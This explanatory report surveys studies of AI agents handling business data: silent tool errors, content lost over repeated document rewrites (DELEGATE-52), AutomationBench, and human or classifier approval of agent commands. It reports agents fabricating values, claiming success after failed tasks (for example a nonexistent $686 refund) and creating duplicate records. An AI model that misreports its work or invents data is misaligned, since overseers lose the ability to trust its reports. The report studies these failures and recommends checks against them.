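The team added two services, including the car service, to see whether the first result would repeat. Neither produced a silent empty result. The other service needed language codes, and the models wrote the correct code for English, `en`, without instructions. The agent trials therefore cover three vendors, and all 88 failures came from one of them.

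Database queries have a similar problem. An agent asked for revenue per customer, excluding trial accounts, may write a query that includes those accounts and runs without an error. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, tested a small model on 100 database questions. With plain instructions, it answered 20 correctly, but 11 of those answers rested on invalid computations. When it first had to record the tables, filters and calculations it would use, it answered 24 correctly, and 11 of those answers also rested on invalid computations. The numbers are too small to show that the record improved the model's work, but the record gives a reviewer something to compare with the request.

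### A wrong value in the agent's history

In the SilentProbe trials, the agent sent a word that the service did not recognize. A tool can also return a wrong value in response to a correct request. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in October 2026 using nine e-commerce workflows, many of them for live-streamed shopping. In their example, a user mostly watches local football, including one video that mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update, the profile tool labels this user's interest "blockchain" instead of "local sports". The label is valid and has some basis in what the user watched.

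Zhang and colleagues recorded the workflows running on inputs from real production logs and chose 167 points where a value mattered to the result. They made three versions of the history up to each point: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value and one with an explicit failure, such as an error message. The agent then continued freely from each version for up to 25 steps. It could always repair the error, because repeating the original tool call returned the correct value.

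The ranges below cover ten models.

| | Correct value | Silent error | Open failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 72–83% | 28–40% | 51–56% |
| Runs in which the agent noticed a problem and acted | Not applicable | 21–34% | 47–59% |

Every model did better with an open failure than with a wrong value, even though an open failure contains no value and so gives the agent less information. A tool that cannot verify a value may therefore do less harm by returning an error than by returning a value that may be wrong.

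Silent errors cut success roughly in half when a language model judged the answers, but this result depends heavily on the judge. Zhang and colleagues also asked six people to judge 100 of the runs, with three people judging each run. The majority accepted 89 answers, while the model accepted 69. Because people rejected only 11 answers in total, they must have accepted at least 26 of the 37 from runs with silent errors, or 70%. Zhang and colleagues think the people were too lenient about unsupported claims, and the sample seems to have been easier than average. Still, the real loss may well be smaller than half.

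### Noticing, refetching and recovering

To repair a silent error, an agent had to notice that something was wrong, call the original tool again (refetching) and use the corrected value in its answer. Many runs failed at each stage.

Agents usually failed to notice the silent errors. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, noticed only about a third of them. Agents that did notice often looked for other evidence instead of fetching the data from the source again. In 57.8% of the runs where agents noticed the error, the latest value they had from the original tool was still the wrong one. Across all ten models, agents refetched the data in only 147 of roughly 1,575 runs with a silent error.

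When the agent noticed a problem, it solved 66% of the tasks if it refetched the data and 39% if it did not. Refetching may not account for the whole difference, because agents that refetch may also be more careful in general. Of the 147 refetches, 87 produced the correct value, nearly all on the first try. The other 60 produced something that matched neither the correct value nor the wrong one.

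About a third of the agents that noticed the wrong data and fetched it again still failed the task. In one run, a silent error had shifted the start and end times of a live stream by 140 seconds. After a separate error about a missing identifier, the agent, running on Qwen3.6-35B, called the original tool again and recovered the correct times more or less by accident. It used them to fetch the viewers' comments. When another tool later returned no information about the opening part of the stream, the agent made up a ten-minute opening, ignored the end time it had recovered and reported the wrong final comment.

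Other agents merged two topics when told to choose one, or added claims about a user's viewing habits that no tool had supplied. Accurate source data does not prevent ordinary reasoning mistakes like these.

In another run, GLM-5.2 never noticed the error. In the history, an article's category had been changed from finance and stocks to pets and cats. The task mentioned the user's interest in news about the battery maker CATL and in earning money with AI, which should have raised doubts. The agent found no finance videos in the user's history, took this as evidence for the cat category and recommended cat litter.

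Wrong categories reduced agents' success the most. When a category was too broad or too narrow, agents noticed about 10% of the errors and succeeded only 18% as often as normal, compared with 61% when the error was a similar but wrong entity, such as a different product. Each type of error had only 17 to 40 cases, so the exact ranking is uncertain. On invoices, though, "building maintenance" in place of "ventilation maintenance" would plausibly be harder to notice than a wrong supplier.

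Some wrong values were harmless. If a rule applies to average viewing times above 60 seconds, an error that changes 64 to 77 makes no difference. A language model judged that 146 of the 167 errors would change the result. When Zhang and colleagues counted only those, success fell by about the same proportion as it did with all 167.

### Telling an agent to be suspicious

Zhang and colleagues tried a remedy called State Checker, which required the agent to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy and whether to verify it before using it. They tested it with three models on about half of the 167 points. All three detected more errors and refetched more often, and GLM-5.2's refetch rate more than tripled. Task success rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved no more tasks than it had without State Checker.

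State Checker acts on the early stages, so it cannot do much about an agent that later misuses the corrected value. It also tells the agent to doubt every result but gives it no rule for deciding which result to trust. An agent that has two different interest labels for the same user needs to know which source takes precedence and to use that source for the rest of the task.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, also found that agents can doubt a result without acting on that doubt. They planted plausible wrong answers in web search results and tested 14 models. On average, the models repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching. The models' written reasoning sometimes questioned the search result and contained the right answer, but they rarely warned the user.

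In those experiments, instructions to verify results worked fairly well and reduced accuracy only slightly when the tools were right. But the agents could use general knowledge or check a sum themselves. An agent copying invoices can't tell from general knowledge what the company ordered, so it needs a second record to check against.

Another instruction worked very well on a narrower problem, in which the tool returns no usable answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. The model never answered dishonestly when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but the value was blanked out, the model answered dishonestly in 45.3% of cases, by inventing or repeating a value or by making up a reason for not giving one. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut dishonest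 answers across all types of failure from 14.10% to 0.87%. This would help with an empty bank-details field, but probably not with a field that contains another supplier's details, because the retrieval would look successful.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) cut tool results short, and agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of those runs. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750, an error much like the lost rows in England. When a file refused access, agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 15.3% of runs and usually admitted that they had no answer. A monitor that compared answers with the tools' outputs raised the share of correct answers across all types of fault from 45.6% to 56.3%, but it could still approve a sum that matched an incomplete table.

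### Repair the interface or the agent?

SilentProbe argues that the remedy is a line of schema rather than a better model. Zhang and colleagues worked on the agent instead. The two approaches are compatible because they address different failures. A list of accepted values in the schema would have stopped "vice_president", but not "blockchain", which is a valid interest. Refetching would have corrected "blockchain", but repeating the search for "vice_president" would have returned nothing again.

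Richer schemas can help detect some wrong data that produces no error message. In *Not Your Usual Type(s)*, Montana, Marc and colleagues (2026) describe a product of their own company, Bauplan, in which each step of a data pipeline declares the columns it expects and their origin. The software can stop a run if a column is missing or has the wrong type. They also describe two tables with the same ticket-class column, one limited to first and second class and the other containing every class. An analysis that mixes them up can look correct but leave people out. A written description and a record of origin help a reader tell the columns apart, but someone has to write the description and keep it accurate.

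Dip and colleagues put the remedy in the harness, the ordinary program that runs an agent's tool calls and passes back the results. Their harness, SilentGuard, makes extra calls to test whether a result can be right. For two conditions *A* and *B*, the number of matching records should satisfy

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

Suppose a supplier has sent 900 invoices, of which 40 are unpaid. The system should find 40 invoices when searching for unpaid ones and 860 when searching for the rest. If it ignores the status filter, it will find 900 in each search. The harness can detect the fault because the two counts add up to 1,800 instead of 900, even though the reply contained no error message.

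How the harness uses this knowledge strongly affects the error rate. In tests with seven open models, agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. When the harness only warned them, the rate was still 70.1%, and many agents mentioned the warning in their answer. When the instructions also allowed them to say that they could not determine the count, the rate fell to 18.2%. When the harness withheld the suspect number, it fell to 1.7%. This fits the limited effect of State Checker, since in both experiments it was easier to make agents doubt a value than to make them stop using it.

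SilentGuard mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer, but correct answers under these faults also fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. A company whose agent posts payments would gladly accept that trade-off, though SilentGuard may be useless to someone who needs a rough count by noon.

The count test can also miss an error, as the unpaid invoices example shows. If the system's word is "open" and it treats "unpaid" as a status that no invoice has, it will find 0 unpaid invoices and 900 others. These add up to the correct total of 900, so the test passes even though the empty result is wrong. Repeating the search with another value does not expose the error either, because the count may well change as expected. To catch this error, the harness needs the list of accepted values, as SilentProbe recommends.

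A harness that has such a list can help the agent recover as well as stop it. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong instructions for nine real APIs, and 89.8% of the answers were wrong. When the harness rejected any parameter name that was not on the API's published list, wrong answers fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, probably because for many of these APIs the rejection included the allowed names. The check did not help when the name was right but the value was in the wrong format. For example, one API silently ignored dates written with the day first, the same kind of mix-up that the clerk avoids with the ventilation supplier's invoices.

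A company usually cannot change a vendor's schema, but it can keep its own list of accepted values and have the harness check every request against it. Somebody has to get that list from the vendor or work it out by trial and error, update it when the vendor adds a status, and decide whether a disputed invoice counts as "open". This is a small part of the work of building an integration, and the company can do it for the few fields where a wrong value would do the most harm.

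## The DELEGATE-52 experiment on content lost when a model rewrites documents

An agent can receive correct data and still change it on the way to the next system. The risk depends on how the agent moves the data. If it writes a short program to copy each value, a supplier's bank account number arrives unchanged because it never passes through the language model. The agent can also read the number and write it out again, in which case the model generates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text before it. The model will usually reproduce the number, but any digit may change because this process doesn't guarantee an exact copy.

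Code that copies data can also make errors, but a faulty program tends to repeat the same error on every similar invoice, which makes it easier to find. A model that regenerates the data may get fifty invoices right and alter the fifty-first.

Agents regenerate data more often than their users may realise. The software developer Armin Ronacher explains that when a model calls a tool, it writes the call and its arguments as text, and another program then carries out the call. So even an agent that fetches an invoice through one API and posts it through another usually retypes every amount.

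### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much of a document survives when a model edits it many times. The three Microsoft researchers ran 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a test they built with 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional domains, ranging from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation.

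In one task, the model must split the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model must merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the team could measure the loss without writing a correct answer for every task. Other tasks convert the amounts to euros or rewrite the ledger in the format of Beancount, an accounting program.

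Each model made ten such round trips, or 20 edits, with each edit starting from the previous one's output. For every domain, the team wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and scores how well they match the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. A score of 75% means that about a quarter of the content, weighted by importance, is missing or wrong, though the document may still be as long as before.

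A round trip can hide some failures, because a model that never split the ledger would get a perfect score for returning it unchanged. To see how often this happened, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 judge about 12,400 single edits. The models attempted the instruction at least partly in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% the attempt was only partial, and a half-finished split is easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

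### How much survived

After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. These three were the leading models of the time, and they corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The average loss across all 19 models was about half. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain for which most models were ready.

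The team then varied the conditions for GPT 5.4.

| Condition | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Main experiment without distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Documents of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Distractor files are related documents that the task does not require, such as Hack Club's expense policy. They made almost no difference at first but lowered scores by about six points by the end. Document size also had a larger effect as the edits went on. The size test used only five domains and no distractors, so its two rows are best compared with each other. When the team extended the chain to 100 edits, GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7% and was still losing content.

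The size result suggests giving an agent one invoice at a time instead of a file of two hundred. A program should split the file, though, because splitting and merging were among the operations on which models lost the most content.

### From 25% to a loss per edit

If each edit preserves a share *r* of the content, *n* edits preserve *r*^*n*. The three leading models preserved 75% over 20 edits, so

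*r*^20 = 0.75, which gives *r* = 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986

That is a loss of about 1.4% per edit, or one wrong entry in a ledger of seventy. Most people would miss it when looking over the result, but after 20 edits at that rate, a quarter of the ledger would be wrong.

The formula assumes that every edit loses the same share of the content, but in the experiment the loss slowed down. In the 100-edit test, GPT 5.4 had 72.9% of the content left after 20 edits. At that rate it would have had 21% left after 100, but it kept 58.7%. Repeated tasks probably explain part of the difference, because models lose less when they repeat a task. Each set of documents came with only five to ten tasks, so the long chains repeated them many times. In a separate comparison, GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1% when it repeated a single task for all 20 edits and at 66.9% when the tasks varied.

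The average also describes single documents poorly. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. Within 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had one, as did 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT 5.4's. These failures accounted for 81% to 86% of the three models' losses. For Claude Opus 4.6, the published figures imply that runs with a critical failure lost about 53 points each to such failures, although scores sometimes recovered a little afterwards. Its smaller errors together lowered its score by about four points per run. So roughly half of the documents came through nearly intact, the other half lost about half of their content, and hardly any lost a steady 1.4% per edit.

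This makes early checks misleading. In the first round trip, 86% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had no critical failure, so a manager who checks only the first day's work will probably see nothing wrong. Early scores were also a poor guide for choosing between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

Counting records would not have caught most of the damage. The weakest models mainly deleted content, but deletion explained only 22% to 27% of the loss for the two Claude models. The rest was content that was present but wrong. For example, if a taxi fare moves from travel to catering, even a control total will match, and only a field-by-field comparison with the original will reveal the error.

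### Did tools fail, or only these tools?

Laban and colleagues found that giving models tools did not prevent this damage, although an agent with tools should be able to avoid it by copying with code. They tested four GPT models that could read, write and delete files and run Python programs. All four scored lower with tools than without them, by about six points on average. GPT 5.4's final score was 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without. One likely reason is that using tools made the models process two to five times as much text, and models handle long inputs less reliably.

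The models also made limited use of code. GPT 5.4 used only code for 45% of its edits and wrote out the new files directly for 49%. For GPT 4.1, the shares were 10% and 75%. The published scores combine both kinds of edit, so readers can't tell from them whether the edits made by code preserved more. DELEGATE-52 also leaves out tasks that a short program could finish alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where copying by code works best. The result is therefore evidence against the tools tested and against the hope that a model will use code whenever it should, but only weak evidence against copying by code.

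The programmer Simon Willison made a similar objection in *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a discussion of the paper on the programmers' forum Hacker News. He pointed out that reading a file and writing it back still regenerates the document, with an extra step, and that the models had no search-and-replace tool, which coding agents use to change one passage and leave the rest alone. But one developer of coding agents on the forum doubted that such a tool was any more accurate than a full rewrite, and another user said that Claude Code, which has an editing tool, still loses comments when it moves a function to another file.

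How much search-and-replace helps depends on the edit. It leaves everything outside the changed passage intact, so it works well for correcting one price in a ledger. It does little when splitting the ledger by category, because every entry has to move.

*PatchWrite* (2026) offers some evidence on small corrections. It compares replacing one line of a manuscript with regenerating the whole section, using 192 test jobs on short articles with planted faults and only one model. With ready-made corrections, replacing one line scored 1.00 on the paper's measure of preservation, and regenerating the section scored 0.00. When the model wrote the corrections, 84.9% of the accepted ones fully met the test for fixing the fault. Replacing one line therefore protects the surrounding text but does not ensure that the new line is correct.

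Clearer instructions also help some models. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how much code models changed beyond what a correction required. When the prompt explicitly addressed these unnecessary changes, the excess for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by almost half, from 0.145 to 0.077, and the model solved slightly more tasks. The excess for an older Qwen3 model barely fell, from 0.304 to 0.296.

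For the ledger, it would be safer to have the model choose each entry's category and a program do the copying. A program cannot easily decide whether a taxi to a conference counts as travel or as an event cost. But the model needs to write only "entry 41: travel", and a program can then move entry 41 to the travel file. The model may still choose the wrong category, but it cannot change the date or the amount. DELEGATE-52 allowed the models to work this way but did not require it.

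### A stress test without a human comparison

The paper concludes that current models are "unreliable delegates" and that tools do not reduce the damage. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), published a month later, is more cautious. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for long chains of edits with little human checking, not as a measure of overall ability, task success or user outcomes, or as evidence that AI lacks practical value at work. It puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%, a range that covers the five best models tested, and at under 1% for Python.

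The DELEGATE-52 researchers also write that production systems can reduce the loss with verification loops and domain-specific tools. This is plausible, since even a simple program could reject a merged ledger whose total differs from the original's. But they give no measurements, and Microsoft sells such systems.

One commenter on Hacker News noted that the experiment did not include human editors, and it is hard to guess how they would have done. If a person redid a document 20 times without ever correcting an earlier mistake, about 6% of the fields would be wrong by the end at the error rate that Garza and colleagues found for plain typing, which was 0.29% of fields. At their rate for finding and interpreting data in medical records, 6.57%, it would be 74%. The models' 25% lies between the two. A person with cut and paste would probably do much better than either figure, because most of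 the text would not need retyping.

There seem to be no public DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since the study. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT 4o scored 14.7% and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. On a different test, the analyst firm Signal65 reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 agentic jobs, with no credit for partly finished tasks. It invented answers to 0.7% of the questions whose answers were not in the documents, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5. These results suggest that a loss of 25% is out of date for the best models, but they do not measure how much content a document would lose over 20 rewrites.

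### From documents to business records

Some of the tasks resemble moving business records. For example, rewriting a ledger in Beancount's format is roughly what an agent does when it transfers entries between two accounting systems. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, repetitive documents and those with many numbers lost less content than ordinary prose, which is encouraging for invoices. But structured records, the category that includes accounting, averaged 91.5%, compared with 97.3% for science and engineering.

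The main difference from the experiment is that an invoice normally moves only once, so the early scores are a better guide than the 25%. After one round trip (two edits), the three leading models had lost 3% to 6% of the content of documents much longer than a typical invoice. A mistake in one invoice also does not damage the next. Losses compound only when the same data passes through several rewrites, for example from purchasing to accounts to a monthly report. An agent that rewrites the entire supplier list whenever one supplier changes its address works under conditions very close to the experiment's.

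The original record also usually stays in the sending system, an advantage that the models' output in DELEGATE-52 did not have. A program can therefore compare the two copies before anything irreversible happens, such as a payment. For the supplier list, the company would have to keep the previous version and check that only the one address has changed.

A scanned invoice is a picture, so code can't copy the data from it, and the agent has to read the invoice and regenerate its contents. But the supplier's number and bank details are already in the accounting system, and the quantities and agreed prices are in the purchase order. A program can copy those, so the model only has to read the invoice number, the date and the amounts to be checked against the order.

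## AutomationBench: agents working across several business applications

Business systems often hold several versions of the same fact, so an agent can copy a value exactly and still have picked the wrong one. Zapier, which sells software that connects web applications, built a test with many such cases. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes the test's tasks, which cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources (HR). There are 600 public tasks and at least as many private ones. The agent works in simulated versions of 47 applications, including Gmail, Google Sheets and Slack, which together have about 500 API endpoints. An endpoint is an address to which a program sends a particular kind of request, such as listing meetings or renaming one.

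The agent receives one instruction and cannot ask anyone for clarification. One of its two tools searches the API descriptions by keyword and returns the five best matches, and the other sends a request. When the agent stops, a program inspects the data it left in the applications and ignores the agent's final message. The agent gets credit only if every check passes. Some checks look for things that should not have happened, so an agent can't succeed by emailing everyone in the company.

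### Three customers called Meridian

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one sales task in full. The company has just closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal", and the agent has to mark it as won and notify the right team. It must also confirm the customer's tier, convert currencies if necessary and check for open support escalations (problems that support staff have marked as urgent).

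| What the agent needs | What the applications contain | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| The deal | Meridian Corp, €120,000; Meridian Solutions, $150,000; Meridian Corporation, $95,000 | Meridian Corp |
| Dollars per euro | 1.10 (10 January); 1.30 (25 January) | 1.30 |
| Customer tier | Mid-Market (15 December); Enterprise (12 January) | Enterprise |
| Who gets the notice | A routing policy in an email | The executive team, for an Enterprise customer |
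| Urgent support cases | A critical case on the parent company's account | Notify the support escalation team too |

The deal is worth 120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000. An agent that uses the older rate will report $132,000, which is $24,000 too low. The error would be silent because $132,000 is a valid amount and the email would go out normally. An agent that uses the older tier would send the notice to the vice president of sales, who would have no reason to think it was meant for someone else.

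The result depends on six checks. The agent must mark the right deal as won and send both the executive team and the support escalation team the deal's name, the $156,000 and the Enterprise tier. The other three checks confirm that it sent no notice to the vice president, the small-business team or the general sales team.

Strict scoring makes such a task harder than any of its steps. If an agent gets each of the five choices in the table right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the task 0.9^5 ≈ 59% of the time. In an office, a clerk with a year's experience there would know most of the answers, and a new one would ask which Meridian the message referred to. The test is harsher in that respect, but an agent that runs unattended at night also has nobody to ask.

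### From 9.9% to 56.3%

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, completing 9.9% of the private tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.6% and GPT 5.4 7.6%. LLM Reference's *AutomationBench*, a page of published scores, lists 17.4% for Claude Fable 5 in June, then 30.4% in August and 51.3% in October for the private tasks. In November, Google reported 56.3% and first place for Gemini 4 Neon, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). This appears to be the best overall score as of early December.

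The next table shows the best score in each business function. The December figures come from Zapier, and the three April figures come from Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief*.

| Function | 21 April 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 18.0% | 68.0% |
| Operations | | 68.0% |
| Finance | 8.3% | 65.0% |
| Sales | | 59.0% |
| Support | 10.0% | 46.0% |
| HR | | 43.3% |

The December scores came from several models. GPT-6.2 Astra led in HR and various Gemini 4 models led elsewhere, each at the effort setting where it scored highest.

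Some of the rise may come from changes to the test. The December scores are for version 1.0.6, and Shepard and Salimans had said in April that they would keep fixing bugs. Fixing an impossible task raises scores even if the models haven't improved. But such fixes can't explain much of the rise from 10% to 56%, because the team had already checked in April that models could solve the tasks when given hints. Many developers report scores on the public tasks, which LLM Reference warns are not directly comparable with scores on the private ones.

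Artificial Analysis has also run the private tasks. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides nearly 12,000 checks on 657 tasks into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break. All the models Artificial Analysis tested in July broke guardrails, at rates from 0.46 to 1.26 per task. On the current list, *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Neon completes about 94% of objectives. This is compatible with its 56.3% on Zapier's measure, where missing one of about 18 checks fails the whole task. Artificial Analysis' headline score for the same model, 79.3%, gives credit for partly finished tasks, so it is not comparable with either figure.

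A few small models on that list broke no guardrails, presumably because they changed almost nothing. A company that judged agents only by the damage they did would choose one of these models.

### Hard on purpose

Zapier started from workflows that customers had submitted with negative feedback on its agent product. It used AI models to turn them into fictional tasks, and made a task harder when current models completed it too easily, for example by adding irrelevant records or similar names. The 9.9% score is therefore low partly by design, and is a poor basis for estimating how often an agent would fail at an ordinary transfer, such as copying one clean invoice. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 97%, compared with 1.5% on the main test.

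For each task, Zapier's team wrote a hint sheet that named the endpoints to call and gave clues about the parameters, but not their values. With these hints, small models scored around 80% to 100%. So the agents could mostly carry out the steps, but without the hints they did not know where the facts were or which rule applied. A company could write a similar page for each frequent task, although it would probably help less, because Zapier's team already knew the answers when writing its hints.

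The simulation also requires no authentication, so the agent never has to handle an expired token or a refused permission, and the scores don't measure the risks of concentrating access in one place. Text checks require exact matches, so an agent can fail for a paraphrase that a colleague would have understood. There is no human score for comparison, and the error rates for clerks are not directly comparable because they count single fields rather than whole tasks.

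Zapier sells both agents and conventional automations, so it could benefit from either high or low scores. According to its launch post, it first built the test to choose models for its own products. One result does flatter the company, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 12.8% when it used Zapier's own tool descriptions instead of the applications' APIs. The score rose to 14.3% when the model received only the tools that the task needed. This last improvement is plausible whoever sells the tools, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that an extra, similar-looking tool lowered accuracy.

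### How often "done" is true

AutomationBench does not score the agent's final message, but a manager often has little else to judge the work by. Shepard and Salimans found that 72% of Opus's failures in April involved what they call false confidence, meaning that the agent declared success although the task had failed. The share was 84% for GPT 5.4 and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a task involved a list, such as twelve emails, the models often handled only some of the items but wrote a summary as if they had handled them all. The paper does not explain how the team classified the messages.

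These shares determine how much a report of success is worth. Let *s* be the share of tasks that the agent completes and *f* the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it reports every real success, the chance that a "done" is true is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

In April, Opus completed 9.9% of tasks and reported 72% of its failures as done, so its "done" reports were true only 13% of the time. If an agent reported the same share of its failures as done but completed 65% of tasks, the best score for finance in December, its "done" reports would be true 72% of the time. Given 200 tasks a day, that agent would complete 130 correctly and fail 70. It would report about 20 of the failures as failures and the other 50 as done.

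The 72% is an assumption, because nobody seems to have published a newer *f* for AutomationBench. The current value could be lower or higher. Newer models may report their failures more accurately, but they may also no longer make the obvious mistakes, in which case most of their remaining failures would look like successes.

Other tests found widely varying rates of false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failures by eight families of models in simulated customer service. In one case, an airline agent announced a refund of $686 although the database had no record of it. The share of failures that ended in such a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model trained to reason at length. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to explain why the action should have worked, without checking that it had. In a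 second test, which used older models on personal tasks such as email and payments, the share was 75.8%. It was higher for the easiest tasks (88.2%) than for the hardest (70.1%), so a company can't assume that an agent's reports are reliable on simple work.

*RUIBench* (2026), a more recent study from November, tested agents that control a robot. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. These rates are close to the April figures for office work, but controlling a robot is very different from office tasks such as paying invoices, so the rates only weakly support keeping *f* at 0.72.

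A model can also notice an error and still claim success later. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a 210-step expense reimbursement task attempted by Claude Opus 4.6. At step 124, the agent saw that it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March, called the result a partial success and set out to correct the date. Forty-one steps later, after working through the payment screens, it claimed full success, but the task failed verification.

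Sometimes an agent does the work but puts the result in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to a branch of the main project, but the request it was supposed to update followed a branch in a contributor's own copy, so the person waiting for the change received nothing.

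Raising an agent's success rate is a slow way to make its reports of "done" trustworthy. If the agent still reported 72% of its failures as successes (*f* = 0.72), it would have to complete 93% of its tasks for 95% of these reports to be true. An agent that completes 65% of its tasks could reach the same 95% if it reported no more than about 10% of its failures as successes.

One of Advani's results suggests that this is possible. In airline and retail customer service, where only the agent could change the records, it reported 45% to 48% of its failures as successes. In telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%. Advani treats the independent check as a hypothesis for the difference, since only one domain had it and that domain may differ in other ways. The idea applies only partly to invoices, because a supplier will soon complain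 about a missing payment but may be slower to mention a duplicate.

### A new record instead of the old one

AutomationBench shows how often the final data is wrong but gives few details of how it went wrong. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* provides those details. In May 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues simulated a company with eleven agents in six departments and limited each agent to the tools of its role. The best model completed 62% of 300 tasks.

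In one task, an agent had to update an existing IT incident, INC_051. It searched with a tool that looks up incidents by number, but INC_051 was the incident's identifier, which the system stores separately from its number. The search found nothing, so the agent concluded that the incident did not exist and created a new one, INC_101. Other agents then updated a personnel case, sent an email, booked a meeting and linked a help article, all relating to INC_101 instead of INC_051. The original incident remained unchanged, with nobody assigned to it.

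Yu and colleagues saw several models do this, with help articles as well as incidents. It is worse than an ordinary failure because the company now has two records for one problem, and the work attached to the wrong one looks complete. The same could happen with the supplier numbered 00417 in purchasing and 417 in accounting. An agent asked to change the supplier's address might search the accounting system for 00417, find nothing and create a second record for the supplier. If the accounting system checks for duplicate invoices only within each supplier's record, it could then pay the same invoice twice.

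In other cases, the agents chose the right tool and record but wrote a value that was valid and wrong:

| What the task required | What the agent did | What the system stored |
|---|---|---|
| A new incident in the category "software" | Left out the category | The default, "inquiry-help" |
| An article linked as "applied", meaning that it solved the problem | Put the value in a field called `link_type` instead of `used_as` | The default, "suggested" |
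| A personnel task with the status "ready" | Set the status itself | "Draft" |
| A case assigned to Helen Zhou | Invented a user ID for her | No change |

Two of the four depend on a default. When a system fills an empty field automatically, a missing value becomes a wrong one, and the record looks complete to anyone who opens it. The silent API failures in the SilentProbe study were similar, but they corrupted the data the agent read rather than the company's stored records. A company can prevent some of these errors by making important fields required, so that the system rejects a request without a category.

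Yu and colleagues describe these errors through cases and do not count how often each occurs. They also describe one agent that failed more safely. Its instructions named two people and then referred to "the former". The agent looked for a user called "Former Former", found nobody, stopped and reported what it had not done. This was a much more basic misreading than the mistake with INC_051, but it left no false records, and a person could have corrected it in a minute.

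Permissions can make the agent fail in the safer way. If its token for the task lets it update incidents but not create them, it can only report the problem when the search fails.

### What people approve

Many companies rely on a person to approve what the agent does. This approval is a checkpoint, a point in a process where a person or an independent record can stop an error before it takes effect. It works only if the person can recognise the error. The best measurements come from programmers, whose coding agents ask for permission before running commands.

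Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes this as a sign that review can become habitual. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, since most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval.

A more informative test used dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, a website about software, Anthropic found that testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a number that an office worker with 200 invoices a day would pass before lunch. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous ones, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall over time. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it used them to justify letting the classifier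 replace manual approval by default, but the decline in the testers' blocking rate is what Bainbridge's work would predict.

For the agent that completes 65% of its tasks, such a reviewer would hardly help. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the false reports and lets all the true ones through, the chance that an approved "done" is true becomes

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*(1 − *c*))

If the reviewer catches 13.6% of the false reports (*c* = 0.136), the share of the remaining reports that are true rises from 72% to 75%. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to catch 86% of them. The 13.6% is only a stand-in, because spotting a dangerous command is a different skill from spotting a wrong exchange rate. But a wrong rate is probably harder to spot, because it doesn't look dangerous.

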